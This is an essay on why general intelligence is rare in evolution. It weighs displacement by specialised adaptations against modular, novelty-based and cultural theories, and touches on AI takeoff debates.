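These arguments support the premise that a special-case adaptation beats a general capacity in the situation it evolved for. They do not establish how many of an organism's encounters such adaptations cover, and that cannot be worked out from the number of mechanisms alone. For example, 300 adaptations would cover 84 per cent of encounters in the earlier world of 1,000 cases, but only 64 per cent in the world of 10,000 cases.

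### Building improvisation from specialised parts

Humans do solve problems that none of their ancestors faced. To explain how, Cosmides and Tooby distinguish two meanings of intelligence. Dedicated intelligence is the ability to solve a fixed set of problems. Improvisational intelligence is the ability to devise solutions to new problems, using facts that may hold only locally or briefly. Improvisational intelligence is close to general intelligence as defined earlier.

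Bison find food through dedicated intelligence, using mechanisms they all share for recognising and judging grass. A !Kung San hunter in southern Africa may use an arrow tipped with poison from one local species of beetle, which is toxic only as a larva. No inherited mechanism connects beetles with arrows, so the hunter has to combine several local facts.

Improvisation has a clear advantage over slower methods, because prey can evolve a defence against a hunting method that stays the same for thousands of generations but not against one invented last year. Cosmides and Tooby therefore ask why only one lineage in four billion years has, in their view, evolved this ability. Selection builds mechanisms around conditions that last for many generations and hold across most of a species' range, so it is hard to see how such a mechanism could exploit a fact that is true only in one valley this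 season. They also think that each increase in generality makes the search for a solution exponentially harder.

Their tentative answer is that many dedicated mechanisms work together on the same problem. It is one of several theories that treat the human mind as a toolbox. In this account, the mind recognises each element of a situation as an example of some ancient category, but the combination can be new. For example, a man is a physical object, an animal, someone with beliefs and somebody's son, and the mind applies different inherited knowledge to each description. General rules of inference can then also be useful, because the specialised mechanisms supply the material and limit the search.

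Combining information is risky because a fact that is useful in one place may be dangerous in another. The mushrooms here may be edible while those three miles away are poisonous. Mistakes can also spread, as when one wrong entry in a running total makes every later total wrong. Cosmides and Tooby propose that humans evolved a set of adaptations, which they call scope syntax, to track where, when and for what purpose each piece of information is reliable. For example, knowing that Bo believes his arrows are at the camp helps predict where he will go, but it doesn't help find the arrows if a thief has hidden them by the stream.

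Scope syntax would also let people reason about events that have not happened. A parent can imagine a toddler being hurt by reaching for a knife near the edge of a kitchen counter, and move the knife away, without remembering the injury as a real event.

### Where the two arguments differ

Cosmides and Tooby's argument is the established argument most similar to the displacement argument, but it explains the rarity of general ability differently. They argue that a purely general mechanism would be overwhelmed by too many possibilities, even in an animal with no special-case adaptations. The displacement argument applies even to a general-purpose capacity that works well. Their reasoning supports pre-emption, the idea that a purely general mechanism could never have worked, but it does not describe how a lineage would lose a useful general capacity.

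The two arguments also differ on what happens as specialised mechanisms accumulate. Cosmides and Tooby regard having many of them as necessary for improvisation, whereas according to the displacement argument, having many makes improvisation less useful. Both effects could occur in one animal.

The worked example suggests which effect would be larger. In the world where each case is half as common as the one before, eight adaptations reduced the general capacity's value to 0.002. Even if they had also made the capacity infallible in the remaining encounters, its value would have risen only to 0.004, less than a tenth of the 0.05 needed for selection to keep it. In the world of 1,000 cases, 66 adaptations left 36 per cent of encounters uncovered, so the same improvement would raise the capacity's value from 0.18 to 0.36. Specialised mechanisms therefore help the general capacity most where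 many rare situations remain, and there it was already worth keeping.

If James was right, animals with more instincts should improvise better, but if displacement is common, they should improvise less well once their instincts cover most of the situations they meet. The beavers and ants that Darwin and Pouchet discussed fit James's view, but comparisons between such different animals are weak evidence.

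### Motives without fixed methods

The psychologists Dan Chiappe and Kevin MacDonald replied in *The evolution of domain-general mechanisms in intelligence and learning* (2005). They accepted that modules are the best solution to stable, recurrent problems, and that humans could not have evolved with only general problem-solving abilities. But they thought evolutionary psychologists had neglected motives. Hunger gives a child a problem to solve, and relief from hunger signals that the child has solved it, but neither determines the method. The child may get a parent's attention, copy someone else, repeat what worked before, stumble on something new or make a plan. Other inherited motives, such as those for safety, love and social status, set other goals.

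This is a good answer to the example of the woman and the pizza. An animal needs different standards for choosing food and for choosing a partner, but it can use the same abilities to learn and plan in both cases.

Chiappe and MacDonald think hunger also prevents combinatorial explosion, because a hungry child concentrates on actions that are likely to bring food, including those that worked before. This is less convincing when nothing has worked before, since hunger alone would not show the animal in the earlier example which of its million sequences ends in food. Signs of progress would help far more. If a smell of food grew stronger after every correct step, the animal could work out each of the six steps separately, in at most 60 trials altogether. Hinton and Nowlan's simulated organisms had no such signs, which is why their problem was so hard. The difficulty of general learning therefore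 depends on how much feedback a problem gives, as well as on how general the learner is.

Chiappe and MacDonald's second reply concerns how often situations recur. They emphasise how unstable the ancestral environment was, with irregular shifts between forest and cold steppe, some within decades, and they connect this instability with the growth of mammalian brains. Evolutionary psychologists had described that environment mainly as a set of lasting regularities. In the earlier calculation, a general-purpose capacity kept its advantage if slightly more than one encounter in 10,000 changed to a new kind in each generation. In a changing climate, situations involving food and shelter could easily change faster than that. Climate would have had less effect on problems such as recognising a cheat, so its changes might have preserved general ability for some purposes while specialised mechanisms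 took over others.

The same paper suggests that learning should be specialised, with strong inherited biases, where a problem recurs and mistakes do serious harm. Weak biases are enough where conditions vary and trial and error carries little risk. Rats have a specialised form of learning that lets them associate illness with food even after a long delay. Pavlov's dogs learned that a bell came before food, although nothing in their ancestors' lives had connected the two. That kind of learning relies on much broader regularities, such as causes coming before their effects and usually occurring close to them in time.

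Some animals also seem to improvise. The biologist Bernd Heinrich hung meat from a perch on long strings, and some ravens suddenly solved the problem by pulling up a length of string, holding it with a foot and pulling again. Each movement may be innate, but the sequence was new. In a 1984 experiment, pigeons that had separately learned to push a box and to peck a banana-like object combined the two skills to solve a problem, while pigeons that had learned only one skill failed. Chiappe and MacDonald use these cases to support general mechanisms, but the cases also fit the theory that improvisation combines older, narrower abilities. It is harder to reconcile them with the claim that only one lineage improvises.

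The paper also questions whether scope syntax is an alternative to a general mechanism. An ability to think about the reliability of beliefs would apply to every subject a person has beliefs about. If humans have this ability, the theory of specialised mechanisms contains at least one very general component.

Within a single lifetime, people can come to rely on narrower skills for tasks that first required general ability. Chiappe and MacDonald cite a 1988 study by the psychologist Phillip Ackerman, in which people's scores on measures of g affected how well they did early in learning a task, but the effect disappeared with enough practice on a consistent task. General ability remains useful after a person masters one task because they can still use it on the next. Evolution could remove it only if new tasks became too rare or too unimportant to justify keeping it.

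### Novelty as a domain

Kanazawa (2004), in *General Intelligence as a Domain-Specific Adaptation*, tried to fit general intelligence into the modular view by giving it a domain of its own, evolutionary novelty. He argued that specialised mechanisms dealt with most of ancestral life, and that general intelligence evolved for the few problems they could not handle. Koenigshofer (2017), in *General Intelligence*, quotes his three examples: lightning starts a fire near the camp, a severe drought removes all the usual foods, and a flash flood separates someone from their band. In Kanazawa's account, general intelligence became important everywhere only because people now live among so many things their ancestors never met.

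This theory describes an animal with high coverage, whose few remaining problems are serious enough to make a general capacity worth having. Using the figures in the worked example, those problems must account for more than a tenth of everything that affects fitness. If one encounter in 100 were novel, each novel encounter would have to matter more than 11 times as much as an ordinary one, which is plausible for fires and floods. If only one in 10,000 were novel, each would have to matter more than about 1,100 times as much.

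Several critics objected that novel problems cannot shape an adaptation, because selection needs similar conditions over many generations and a truly novel problem has not happened before. Kanazawa argued in 2010 that novel problems could still have shaped one if they occurred "frequently enough", with a different problem each time, and had serious enough consequences. Koenigshofer finds this contradictory, because a problem that occurs frequently is not novel. He also quotes Scott Barry Kaufman and colleagues, who argued in 2011 that most rare events affect too few individuals to exert consistent selection pressure.

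The point about rarity applies to each event separately but not to all of them together. As in the world of 1,000 cases, an ability that helps with many rare problems is useful in every generation, whichever ones occur, so the need for a general ability can recur even when no particular problem does.

Rats are a small-scale example. According to Chiappe and MacDonald, rats encountered new foods throughout their evolution, but nothing in their past could predict which ones. Rats evolved ways of sampling unfamiliar food that reduce the risk of poisoning, and they prefer new food they have smelled on another rat's breath.

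But selection can fit a mechanism only to a structure that different problems share. New foods share one, since any of them may be poisonous and cause illness after being eaten. A fire, a drought and a flood have no such obvious common feature. Lars Penke and colleagues raised this difficulty in *Evolutionary psychology and intelligence research cannot be integrated the way Kanazawa (2010) suggested* (2011), arguing that novelty includes everything our ancestors had not met and so does not define a coherent problem.

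They also disputed the assumption that g is both a difference between individuals and an adaptation. Kanazawa had treated improvisational intelligence and g as the same thing. Because g describes differences among people, evidence about it bears only indirectly on how general intelligence evolved.

Kanazawa's theory can be tested because it predicts that people with higher g should do better on novel problems but not on evolutionarily familiar ones. In Scientific American's *Is General Intelligence Compatible with Evolutionary Psychology?*, Kaufman explains that he, Colin DeYoung, Deidre Reis and Jeremy Gray examined individual differences on the Wason task. They chose it because evolutionary psychologists had so often used it as evidence for domain-specific abilities. Koenigshofer reports that g predicted reasoning ability even when the content was evolutionarily familiar.

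That result contradicts the prediction, but it does not show that people use one general mechanism for every kind of content. Catching cheats may be an ancient problem, but a four-card puzzle is not, and general ability could help people understand the puzzle. People might also have a specialised mechanism for catching cheats that works better in those with more working memory, the capacity to hold and manipulate information in mind.

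### What recurs in a new problem

Koenigshofer tries to explain how selection could produce general intelligence without treating novelty as the cause. He argues that no problem is entirely new, and writes each one as

*E* = *I* + *n*,

where *I* stands for relations that persist across generations and *n* for details that do not. Lightning starting a fire, an untreated wound becoming infected and a struck stone forming a sharp edge differ in their details, but each involves a cause and an effect. Because the details change from one occasion to the next, selection cannot build a mechanism around them. It can build one around the relation.

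Koenigshofer names three such relations: causality, similarity and covariation (the tendency of one event to predict another). Someone facing a grass fire can compare it with earlier fires, expect it to destroy whatever lies in its path, and throw water or earth on it because these have put out other fires. Koenigshofer compares general intelligence with the human hand. Hands evolved for grasping and manipulating objects, not as an adaptation to new tasks, but people can use them to type and drive because these tasks also involve grasping and manipulating objects.

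Learning supplies the details that change too quickly for genetic evolution to keep up. The indigo bunting, a migratory songbird, navigates by the star around which the night sky appears to turn. The sky's rotation is constant, but the star nearest its centre changes over thousands of years as the Earth's axis shifts. In this account, the bird inherits a readiness to use the rotation and learns which star is currently nearest the centre.

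This repairs the main weakness in the novelty hypothesis by identifying something that recurs. Many rare problems can together create a need for general ability, and the relations they share make a common solution possible.

Koenigshofer also claims that inherited knowledge of these relations eliminates combinatorial explosion, which is harder to accept. Someone who knows that a fire has a cause still has to work out which of many earlier events caused it, and any two things are similar in some respect. Narrowing the search still requires specialised knowledge or signs of progress.

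The account also doesn't explain what resources general intelligence requires. Every lineage has lived with causality, so recurrence alone cannot explain why animals differ so much in general intelligence. The ability may require more resources than most animals can spare, or their special-case adaptations may already handle most of the situations in which causal reasoning would help. The displacement argument needs both conditions to hold, and it is compatible with the recurrence of causality.

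### Can anyone define a domain?

Koenigshofer calls mechanisms for causality and similarity specialised because each evolved in response to a particular regularity, whereas Chiappe and MacDonald call very similar mechanisms general because they work on almost any subject. Part of the dispute therefore depends on what counts as a domain, a difficulty Wheeler and Atkinson had examined in detail.

They found at least five meanings of "domain" in one short passage by two other psychologists: a body of information, the mechanism that processes it, the mechanism's output, the resulting behaviour and the problem itself. They chose the last and defined a domain as one adaptive problem or a set of suitably related ones. Generality is then a matter of degree, just as a desktop computer is more general than a pocket calculator, which is more general than an abacus.

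Wheeler and Atkinson also distinguished mechanisms from the information they use. A general mechanism might avoid combinatorial explosion if it could use only a small store of relevant information. The robot Shakey worked this way, using a general planning program and built-in knowledge of its rooms and blocks. It succeeded, but very slowly and in surroundings that hardly changed. Later robots by Rodney Brooks and others had a separate mechanism for each behaviour, such as avoiding obstacles, and could respond in real time to ordinary, changing surroundings.

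The comparison somewhat supports the view that specialised mechanisms are faster and more reliable. But the robots came from different decades and did different tasks, so the comparison is weak evidence about which kind of brain would have outcompeted the other in evolution.

The phrase "suitably related" causes more trouble for the definition. A crab's shell protects it from predators that cut with pincers and from others that crush. The shell is a relatively general solution if these count as two problems, but a specialised one if surviving attack counts as a single problem. Wheeler and Atkinson found no reason to prefer either description, so the same mechanism can be specific at one level of description and general at another.

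This damages massive modularity more than the displacement argument, because whether the mind consists mainly of specialised mechanisms depends on what "specialised" means, whereas the displacement argument needs only a rough line between narrow and broad. If a crab evolved a separate defence against pincers, and most of its attackers used pincers, its shell would become less valuable whether biologists called the shell general or specialised.

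Coverage is a share of encounters, so it also doesn't depend on how researchers divide life into domains. To measure it, they would have to find out how often an animal's narrower mechanisms succeed without help from the broader one, and how much those successes matter to the animal's survival and reproduction.

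## Whether human general intelligence is a separate achievement, 2002 to 2026

Humans are the hardest case for the displacement argument. They have many specialised adaptations, but they also build aircraft and prove theorems, and nobody inherits solutions to those problems. If specialised adaptations tend to make general ability useless, something must have been different in the human lineage. Some writers think a distinct capacity evolved there. Others think humans have a large set of narrow tools that combine well, or are much less general than they suppose. A third group attributes most of the difference to culture.

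Many of these writers study artificial intelligence (AI). They wanted to know whether machines might improve as abruptly as humans seem to have, so they often discuss human evolution and AI together.

### A distinct capacity

In the 2002 account described earlier, our ancestors accumulated complex but non-general systems until general intelligence evolved. Yudkowsky compares parts of the mind to the heart, which supplies oxygen to every other organ and is not specialised for chasing prey. Without it, the whole body stops working. He thinks many parts of the mind similarly support other parts rather than each handling one kind of situation.

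Existing structures can also take on new functions. Yudkowsky cites evidence from brain damage that the area people use to recognise faces also helps them develop other kinds of very fine visual expertise. He suggests that early human thought used the brain's existing sensory areas, which would have consumed some energy even when idle. A general capacity built this way might need little extra energy at first.

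But special-case adaptations that supply parts for a general capacity also handle some of the cases it would otherwise handle. In the worked example where each case is half as common as the one before, four adaptations were enough to make a general capacity a net burden. If the capacity needed four specialised parts to function, and each part also handled one of the most common cases, it would evolve too late to be useful. In the world of 1,000 cases, a capacity with a burden of 0.05 would still be a net benefit after 133 adaptations. Yudkowsky's history is therefore most plausible where there are many kinds of rare problem.

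LessWrong's reference page *General intelligence* gives a later version of the idea, that very different tasks share underlying cognitive work. A ship's captain, a smith and a spearman all have to plan in nested steps and correct their movements as they go, though an ancient Greek might have thought they had little in common. If humans do that shared work better than chimpanzees, they could be better at all three tasks without an instinct for any of them. The page calls this example greatly oversimplified. It also gives Go as a task that needs no general ability, since programs that could only play that board game learned to play it better than any human.

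The argument starts from the fact that humans outperform other primates at a huge variety of tasks, which would be a strange coincidence if the tasks had nothing in common. But people learn sailing, smithing and fighting from one another, so the common cause could be a better ability to learn from others, together with a long history of things worth learning.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares restated the case in *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, part of the online material for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They describe generality as a matter of degree and concede that nobody has a mature formal theory of it. They judge it by how much something can learn rather than how much it already knows.

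They illustrate the difference with two people who move to a new town. Alice memorises each route she needs, while Beth studies a map. Alice may be faster on her own routes, but Beth can drive anywhere and plan around traffic. The example also illustrates how a specialised method can displace a general one. A town with 50 destinations has 2,450 one-way routes between them, far too many to memorise. But if Alice only drives from home to three places and back, she needs just six routes, and studying the map would waste her time.

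### A large set of tools

The economist Robin Hanson, who made the earlier comparison with spare bones, thinks human brains may resemble the metabolism of single-celled organisms, which make many more enzymes than they need in any one environment. Making the extra enzymes is a considerable burden, but many different sets of enzymes can then do the same job, so random mutations can produce new arrangements without ruining the old ones. In a toy model of an electronic circuit, four logic gates were enough to produce every behaviour under study, but blind search could easily find new behaviours only when the circuit had sixteen.

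On this view, a brain is general because it has an extra-large collection of specialised modules and some simple ways of searching for useful combinations of them. In support, Hanson notes that people use less of the brain for a task as they master it, that they often recover abilities after an injury, and that even losing half the brain may not greatly reduce performance. These patterns are consistent with spare modules, but a single flexible learning system could also produce them.

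If Hanson is right, there is no separate general capacity for special-case adaptations to displace. Each new module adds to the possible combinations, so 20 modules form 190 pairs and 40 form 780. But most combinations will be useless, and finding the useful ones takes longer as the total grows. Cosmides and Tooby gave specialised mechanisms a similar role in improvisational intelligence, but thought the mind also needs ways to prevent facts that are true only in some situations from causing errors in others.

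Displacement could still occur in a different form. Hanson guesses that someone running a simulated human brain for a single job could often remove 50 to 90 per cent of it before performance suffered. If an animal's problems were equally narrow and stable, selection should favour keeping the modules the animal used every day and removing the spare ones that made new combinations possible.

### Are humans really general?

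Stuart Armstrong, who studies the risks of AI, questioned how general human intelligence is in *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* (2014). He pointed out that people would be hopeless at predicting what a randomly chosen, complicated computer program does, and that they learn well only when a problem comes in a form that suits them. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, replied that nothing with limited computing power could make such predictions.

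Armstrong also mentioned the no-free-lunch theorems, which many people use to argue that general intelligence is impossible. The lecture notes *No Free Lunch*, from the Technical University of Berlin, give the usual statement that all algorithms perform equally well when averaged over all possible problems, and no better than random guessing.

Suppose red, blue and yellow berries can each be safe or poisonous, which makes eight possible worlds, all equally likely. A bird has eaten red and blue berries without harm. Two worlds fit its experience, one where yellow berries are safe and one where they are poisonous. Whichever the bird expects, it will be right half the time. When every possibility is equally likely, the cases an animal has seen contain no information about the cases it hasn't.

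Now suppose that berries tend to be alike. The world in which all berries are safe and the world in which all are poisonous each have a probability of 35 per cent, and the other six worlds have 5 per cent each. If the first two colours are safe, the third is also safe with probability 0.35 / (0.35 + 0.05), or 87.5 per cent. Learning works very well here, although the theorem still holds for the average over all possible worlds.

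*What are the no free lunch theorems* describes the theorems as often irrelevant in practice. An algorithm that does well on some sequences must do badly on others, but the others may be random noise or sequences designed to fool it. According to *The No Free Lunch theorem for dummies*, even Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that no real computer could run, does worse than chance forever on some sequences. Arbital's *No-Free-Lunch theorems are often irrelevant* adds that human intelligence already works in the real world, so no such theorem can rule out an intelligence that is at least as good.

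The theorems also don't favour specialists. A bird born to avoid yellow berries would be right in half of the eight equally likely worlds, the same as a learner. In the world where berries tend to be alike, it would be right only half the time, while a learner that had already found two colours safe would be right 87.5 per cent of the time. The theorems show that any method needs a world that suits it, but not whether the real world suits narrow or broad methods.

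Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, go further than Armstrong and claim that human intelligence is not general "in any meaningful way". In their view, evolution specialised humans for survival in the physical world, and people cannot see their own blind spots. Their main example is Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the best chess player ever, who plays poorly compared with programs that are not especially hard to write.

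They propose replacing artificial general intelligence as a goal with superhuman adaptable intelligence, or SAI. Such an AI would be able to learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans do, and also to do useful tasks that humans cannot. They judge a system by how quickly it learns new tasks and how many it can learn.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk had objected that this line of argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They said a human brain could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real brains have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

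That reply is right about universal ability, but general intelligence does not require it. Carlsen learned chess to a very high level, although his ancestors' survival never depended on playing it. His losses to computers show that a specialist can beat a generalist at the specialist's own task, which is a premise of the displacement argument. Goldfeder and colleagues also accept that people can quickly learn "a wide range of incredible things". Much of the disagreement is therefore about what "general" means.

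Their more substantial argument is that a system with a fixed amount of energy has less for each task as it takes on more tasks. This assumes that effort spent on one task does nothing for the others, whereas Yudkowsky thinks that most tasks share a lot of their work. Suppose each of 20 tasks needs 10 units of machinery. If the tasks have nothing in common, a generalist needs 200 units. If 8 of the 10 units are the same for every task, it needs only 8 + 20 × 2 = 48. A specialist in one task needs only 10 units, but 20 specialists together need 200.

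Armstrong offered a model in which specialists do better than generalists. A mind has social, spatial and scientific abilities, each scored from 0 to 100, and its power is the product of the three scores. He supposed that minds scoring (10, 10, 10), (20, 20, 5) and (100, 5, 5) might take equal effort to build. Their powers are 1,000, 2,000 and 2,500, so the most specialised mind is the most powerful, even though multiplying the scores penalises any weakness. He also supposed that abilities interfere, so that combining a social expert with a spatial expert produces only (21, 21, 5), with a power of 2,205, less than either expert alone. If the abilities combined perfectly, the result would be (100, 100, 5), with a power of 50,000. The outcome depends almost entirely on how much specialised abilities interfere when they share a brain, and Armstrong had no measurements of that.

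Dai objected by asking why, if specialised minds were usually better, evolution had not already filled the niches that human engineers and programmers now occupy. A possible answer from the displacement argument is that no animal before humans faced problems in chemical engineering, so selection could not produce adaptations to them. Human success in such jobs shows that general ability wins where problems are too new for specialised adaptations to exist, but not that it would still win if the same problems lasted for a million years.

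### Knowledge that accumulates outside the brain

Many anthropologists think people rely less on their own general intelligence than they suppose. *Through Time and Across Traits* summarises the cultural niche hypothesis, which holds that the key human adaptation is accurate learning from others, because it lets a population build up local knowledge that nobody could work out alone.

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich's best-known example is bitter manioc, a root crop that contains cyanide. Thorough soaking and toasting make it edible. As *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture* explains, small amounts of cyanide do serious harm over a long time, even when nobody can taste them. Someone who skipped a tedious step would notice nothing wrong and might conclude that the step was unnecessary, so copying the whole process is safer than reasoning about it.

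The same paper points out that modest intelligence can achieve a great deal if a whole population applies it for many generations. Even today's paper clips and dinner forks came after a series of worse versions. Inventors and imitators still need some intelligence, but no single person has to understand the whole solution.

The psychologist Cecilia Heyes applies the idea to thinking. Sperber's *Instinct or gadget* describes her view as being that humans share their cognitive instincts with other primates and are special because of "cognitive gadgets" that they learn from one another. Reading is a clear example, since writing is only a few thousand years old. Sperber objects that Heyes says very little about how the environment helps instincts develop. If instincts also need the right surroundings, the line between an instinct and a gadget is less clear than her account requires.

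Two other papers suggest that the biological difference between humans and other apes may have been small at first. *Cognitive novelties, informational form, and structural-causal explanations* describes an approach in which a mind much like a living chimpanzee's needed only slight changes in social tolerance, self-control, working memory and attention. Humans could then build information-rich surroundings, which helped new abilities develop. *The origins of human cumulative culture* notes that researchers have found most of the supposedly unique abilities behind human culture in other species. It treats advanced human cognition as a result of selection for passing on knowledge efficiently, not as the original cause of culture.

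Like a special-case adaptation, a practice such as soaking manioc handles one recurrent problem and little else, but it is not in the genes. Culture could therefore displace individual reasoning. In the world of 1,000 cases, 66 adaptations left 36 per cent of encounters uncovered. If cultural recipes dealt with three-quarters of those, only 9 per cent would remain, and a capacity that solved half of them would bring a benefit of 0.045, slightly less than the 0.05 subtracted for having it. *The coevolution of cognition and sociality* (Hahn, Sergiou and colleagues, 2025) makes a related point about animals. Researchers usually treat group life as a source of uncertainty that favours intelligence, but it can also reduce uncertainty and with it the need for intelligence.

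People who follow recipes still need some general ability. They have to recognise whom to copy, learn thousands of unrelated practices and occasionally improve them. Culture may therefore lower the value of working things out alone but raise the value of learning from others, which is also a general-purpose capacity.

### Pope's account and its critics

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, gives culture the largest role. The "sharp left turn" is a predicted moment when an AI's abilities suddenly spread to many new areas. Some people who predict it cite human history as a precedent. Pope replies that the sudden change in human history had a special cause that does not apply to AI.

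In most species, nearly everything an animal learns is lost when it dies, and only genetic changes pass to the next generation. Humans pass on part of what they learn, so each generation can start from what earlier ones discovered. Pope supposes that a brain makes two small changes a second for 20 years, or about 1.2 billion in a generation. He calculates that culture would advance about 100,000 times faster than genetic evolution even if people passed on only one ten-thousandth of what they learned.

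In this account, brains improved smoothly as they grew, and nothing dramatic happened until knowledge could accumulate. Humans gained broader abilities because there was more to learn, much of it through science, rather than because of any small change in the brain's design.

The figure of 100,000 does not measure progress, because it equates one change in one brain with one generation of natural selection. A change in a brain may record only where somebody left a cup, whereas a generation of selection reflects differences in how well thousands of individuals survive and reproduce.

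Critics also doubt that evolution had left such a large opportunity unused. Many animals already pass on information through teaching, imitation and changes to their surroundings. In two regions of the monkey brain, about a tenth of neurons respond both when a monkey acts and when it sees another perform the same action, which could help it imitate. The critics find it odd that other species did not pass on more knowledge if doing so would have been so useful. Pope's defenders answer that animals cannot pass on much general knowledge in any of these ways without language.

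Another possibility is that our ancestors could already copy well enough but had too little worth copying. A few early practices, such as controlling fire, may then have made better copying more valuable. Humans have been evolving alongside culture for thousands of generations, so comparing humans and apes today cannot show whether human children's unusual ability to absorb knowledge started cumulative culture or resulted from it.

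The cultural account also has to explain why the ability to reason about almost anything and the ability to accumulate culture appeared at about the same time in the same lineage. The two abilities may depend on the same changes in the brain, or each may have made the other more useful. Either way, the importance of culture does not rule out a distinctive general capacity in human brains.

### What evolution was selecting for

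In 2018 the AI researcher Paul Christiano questioned whether the speed of human evolution shows that a small change in brain design can bring an enormous gain in ability. Humans became far more capable than chimpanzees within a few million years, but Christiano argued that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for inventing technology, doing science or accumulating culture. Simple changes might therefore have made chimpanzees much better at all three, but selection would have done little to favour those changes.

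Selection also does not favour traits for their future benefits. A slightly better teacher may help the group's descendants centuries later while gaining almost nothing personally. As a species and its environment change, a skill that brought little advantage can quickly become valuable. Christiano concluded that abilities evolution is not selecting for can change abruptly even though fitness changes gradually. But AI developers select for usefulness all the time, so he expected the usefulness of AI to grow more smoothly.

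Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, examined this argument in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*. He thought chimpanzees had fairly good general and social skills but seriously lacked cultural ones, such as language, imitation and teaching. He considered three possible reasons for this gap and gave a rough probability that each was the most important.

| Why other species lack advanced cultural skills | Ngo's probability |
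|---|---|
| The skills are not very useful until general and social skills approach human levels | 40% |
| The skills would be useful, but selection does not favour them directly | 45% |
| The skills are too complex to evolve without better general and social skills | 15% |

Ngo based the idea that culture is of little use at first on research about copying errors. If each person copies a skill correctly with probability *p*, a chain of copying lasts on average for 1 / (1 − *p*) attempts, including the one that fails. Raising *p* from 90 to 95 per cent doubles this average from 10 attempts to 20, and raising it to 99 per cent brings it to 100. A small improvement in general ability could therefore make culture much more useful. But some skills are much easier to copy than others, so skills would pass the threshold for lasting at different times, and the number of lasting skills might grow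 gradually.

Christiano's view fits best with the idea that selection did not favour cultural skills directly. Language is useless to a speaker with no listeners, and listeners have to worry about lies. Ngo was not fully convinced, because many kinds of altruism faced similar obstacles and still evolved, often by starting among relatives. He gave only a 50 per cent chance that simple changes would make chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture. He also thought AI developers might overlook simple and powerful ideas for long periods, as evolution may have done.

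*My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* raises a different objection. Evolution moves in small steps, so if ability rose very quickly, some of those steps must have produced large gains. The post treats this as weak evidence that at some levels of intelligence small changes produce large gains, whatever evolution was selecting for. A reader replied that evolution may have begun selecting for intelligence very late, and that progress after that could have been steady and only looked sudden compared with the billions of years before.

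### How instincts could delay general intelligence

Christiano's argument works only if there is a reason why selection favoured general ability so little for so long. Displacement or pre-emption could be that reason, even if a general capacity was easy to build.

The world of 1,000 cases shows how this could produce a late and rapid rise. Suppose, again with hypothetical figures, that a general capacity carries a penalty of 0.15 and 133 special-case adaptations already exist. Then 5 per cent of encounters change to new kinds, each too rare or too recent for an adaptation.

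| Stage | Adaptations | Encounters left uncovered | Worth of the general capacity | Outcome at a cost of 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 133 | 27% | 0.135 | Never spreads |
| After 5% of encounters become new | 133 | 31% | 0.153 | Begins to spread |
| After adaptations that no longer pay disappear | 63 | 40% | 0.200 | Strongly favoured |
| If the new kinds of encounter later vanish | 63 | 37% | 0.184 | Kept |

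A small change in the environment makes the capacity just useful enough for selection to favour it, even if it is no easier to build than before. Once it has spread, the rarest adaptations are no longer useful enough to be maintained, and their loss makes the capacity still more valuable. The capacity then survives even if the environment returns to what it was.

Each unnecessary adaptation lowers fitness by less than 0.001, so selection would probably need more than 10,000 generations to remove it. At 20 years per generation, that would take at least 200,000 years, which is short compared with the several million years since the human and chimpanzee lineages separated.

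The example shows only that instincts could have held general intelligence back. If they did, humans should have lost some special-case adaptations that other apes still have. Darwin thought humans perhaps had slightly fewer instincts than their nearest relatives, and William James thought they had more than other animals, but neither counted them. A fall in the penalty for having the capacity, from 0.15 to 0.13, could also have started the rise without any change in the environment. A possible cause of such a fall comes from the expensive tissue hypothesis, which, according to *Through Time and Across Traits*, proposes that a better diet allowed our ancestors' guts to shrink, freeing energy for a larger brain.

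### What rarity can show

A capacity can be rare because it is very hard to evolve, because its drawbacks outweigh its benefits in most species, or because special-case adaptations evolved first and left little need for it. The rarity of human-like intelligence therefore doesn't establish that it is very hard to evolve, though people often infer this. The table covers a hypothetical million lineages, of which only one evolves general intelligence.

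| Explanation | Lineages in which it would pay | Chance of evolving where it pays | Expected number that evolve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very hard to build | 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 |
| Easy to build, but almost never worth having | 1 | Certain | 1 |
| Fairly hard to build and seldom worth having | 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 |

All three explanations predict the same count, so the count is not evidence for any one over the others. The human case adds little evidence, because anyone who asks the question belongs to a lineage that succeeded, however unlikely success was.

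*The evolution of language by sexual selection* disputes the claim that other apes lack language because it was too hard to evolve. It compares this to the creationist claim that eyes could not have evolved. Evolution works in small steps and has built many impressive things. The comparison is less helpful than it looks, because eyes evolved independently many times and human language apparently evolved once. If language is as easy to evolve as eyes, something else must explain why other apes do not have it.

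According to the same paper, a difference in habitat is probably not enough. Early humans lived mainly on savannah and chimpanzees mainly in rainforest, but it is hard to see why life on the savannah would require so much more intelligence. This is close to the problem that led Wallace to doubt natural selection, though it is less serious if a small difference in habitat can be enough to make a general capacity advantageous, as in the example above. That example explains why the capacity spreads and persists, but not why human ability went so far beyond what savannah life seems to require.

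To tell the explanations apart, researchers would need to know how often general ability would have been useful in lineages that never evolved it. If many animals live with rapid change and plentiful food but still learn poorly, it becomes more likely that general ability is rare because it is hard to evolve. If it tends to appear wherever conditions favour it, as similar levels of problem-solving in distantly related animals would suggest, it becomes more likely that it is rare because of its disadvantages or because specialised adaptations pre-empt it. A moderate ability to solve new problems could also be easy to evolve and fairly common, while the human level is rare for a different reason.

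### When intelligence creates its own problems

The idea of a cognitive niche, which the psychologist Steven Pinker has helped develop, may explain why human ability advanced so far. As *Psychedelics, Sociality, and Human Evolution* describes it, humans adapt to a wider range of environments than other animals mainly by thinking. Selection favoured improvisational intelligence because the benefits of the many solutions it produced outweighed its drawbacks.

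Those solutions also change the problems that people face. *Triadic (ecological, neural, cognitive) niche construction* describes how new mental abilities let our ancestors alter their habitats, from hunting grounds to farmland and eventually cities. Each new habitat then favoured further changes in the brain. The paper suggests that this feedback may have made human evolution faster than it would have been with outside changes alone.

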